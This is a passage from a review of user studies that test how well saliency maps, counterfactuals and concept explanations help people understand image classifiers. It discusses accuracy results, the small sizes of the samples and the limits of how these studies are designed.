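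Sixt and colleagues ran a stricter test using generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differed in the position of their legs. The animals' colour and the shape of their blocks also carried some information about the class. Each participant saw one of three displays and then decided whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The first display was a plain grid of images sorted by class score. The second showed counterfactual images, in which an animal changed gradually as its score rose. The third highlighted concepts that a program had found in the network's activations.

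The 192 participants kept in the analysis were right 80.8 per cent of the time with the grid, 84.5 per cent with counterfactuals and 32.2 per cent with concepts. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The difference between the grid and counterfactuals was not significant overall, but counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias (82 per cent compared with 59). They also led more people to believe that the background mattered, because the edits changed the background slightly.

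That belief was partly right. Changing only the background altered the predicted class in 2.6 per cent of images, compared with 3.9 per cent for block shape, which the researchers counted as relevant. Unlike the background, block shape pushed the output in a fairly consistent direction. Some participants may have failed because they understood "relevant" differently from the researchers.

Few studies have compared attribution and causal explanations on the same task. Adebayo and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with TCAV, but TCAV does not intervene on the concept in an image. Sixt and colleagues had no group with attribution maps, but they cite an experiment by Silvan Mertes and colleagues (2020) that compared counterfactuals with LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation. People used the explanations to predict a classifier's output on chest X-rays, and counterfactuals gave them a better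 understanding of the classifier than the other two methods did. None of these studies tested sufficient pixel sets such as ReX's.

### Recent studies and the limits of these designs

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test different things from the earlier ones, so they neither confirm nor overturn the earlier findings. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at photographs with at least two objects and said which class a heat map pointed to. *ConEx* (2026) asked 58 people to match a highlighted concept with one of five candidates. Both tasks test whether people can read an explanation, which is necessary but not sufficient for understanding the classifier.

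Other studies collect participants' opinions. The 65 graduate students in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) rated whether a map gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification. More trust is an improvement only if the classification is right. In *LLEXICORP* (2025), participants agreed only 61 per cent of the time that the highlighted areas showed the concept. When they accepted both the areas and the visual pattern, they called the explanation useful 89 per cent of the time. Their ratings of usefulness were thus associated with plausibility.

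Samples are often small once researchers divide them into groups. Colin and colleagues had about 30 people for each method and task, and *SketchXplain* (2026) interviewed 15 people about explanations in the form of sketches. Studies have even fewer expert participants. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 11 machine learning researchers, who judged 68 per cent of predictions correctly with Grad-CAM and 77 per cent with similar training images, but only five people were in one group and six in the other. These researchers were experts in neural networks, not in the subject of the pictures. A radiologist might notice that a map highlights the wrong part of a scan, or be more easily persuaded by one that highlights the right part.

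The tasks are also easier than most real ones. Participants usually choose between two classes or judge a short list of attributes, and they may have only a few minutes to learn what a map means. Someone who works with one classifier for months could learn when its maps are misleading. Real faults may be much harder to see than snow or a text tag. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is far from real use, and recommend testing explanations with experts in the field the explanations are meant for.

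Finally, a study tests a method together with the way it is displayed. Kim and colleagues simplified two methods that compare parts of an image with typical patches from the training set, because the full explanations overwhelmed people in pilot studies. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the simplified version hid the activation values and no longer followed how the models classify an image. A comparison of ReX with LIME would have a similar problem if one group saw a cut-out of the image and the other saw a coloured map. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) avoids part of this problem by showing each heat map beside a masked image and keeping the visible area the same for every method. But its 43 participants had to name the object in the masked image, which tests whether a person, rather than the classifier, can recognise the object from the visible pixels.
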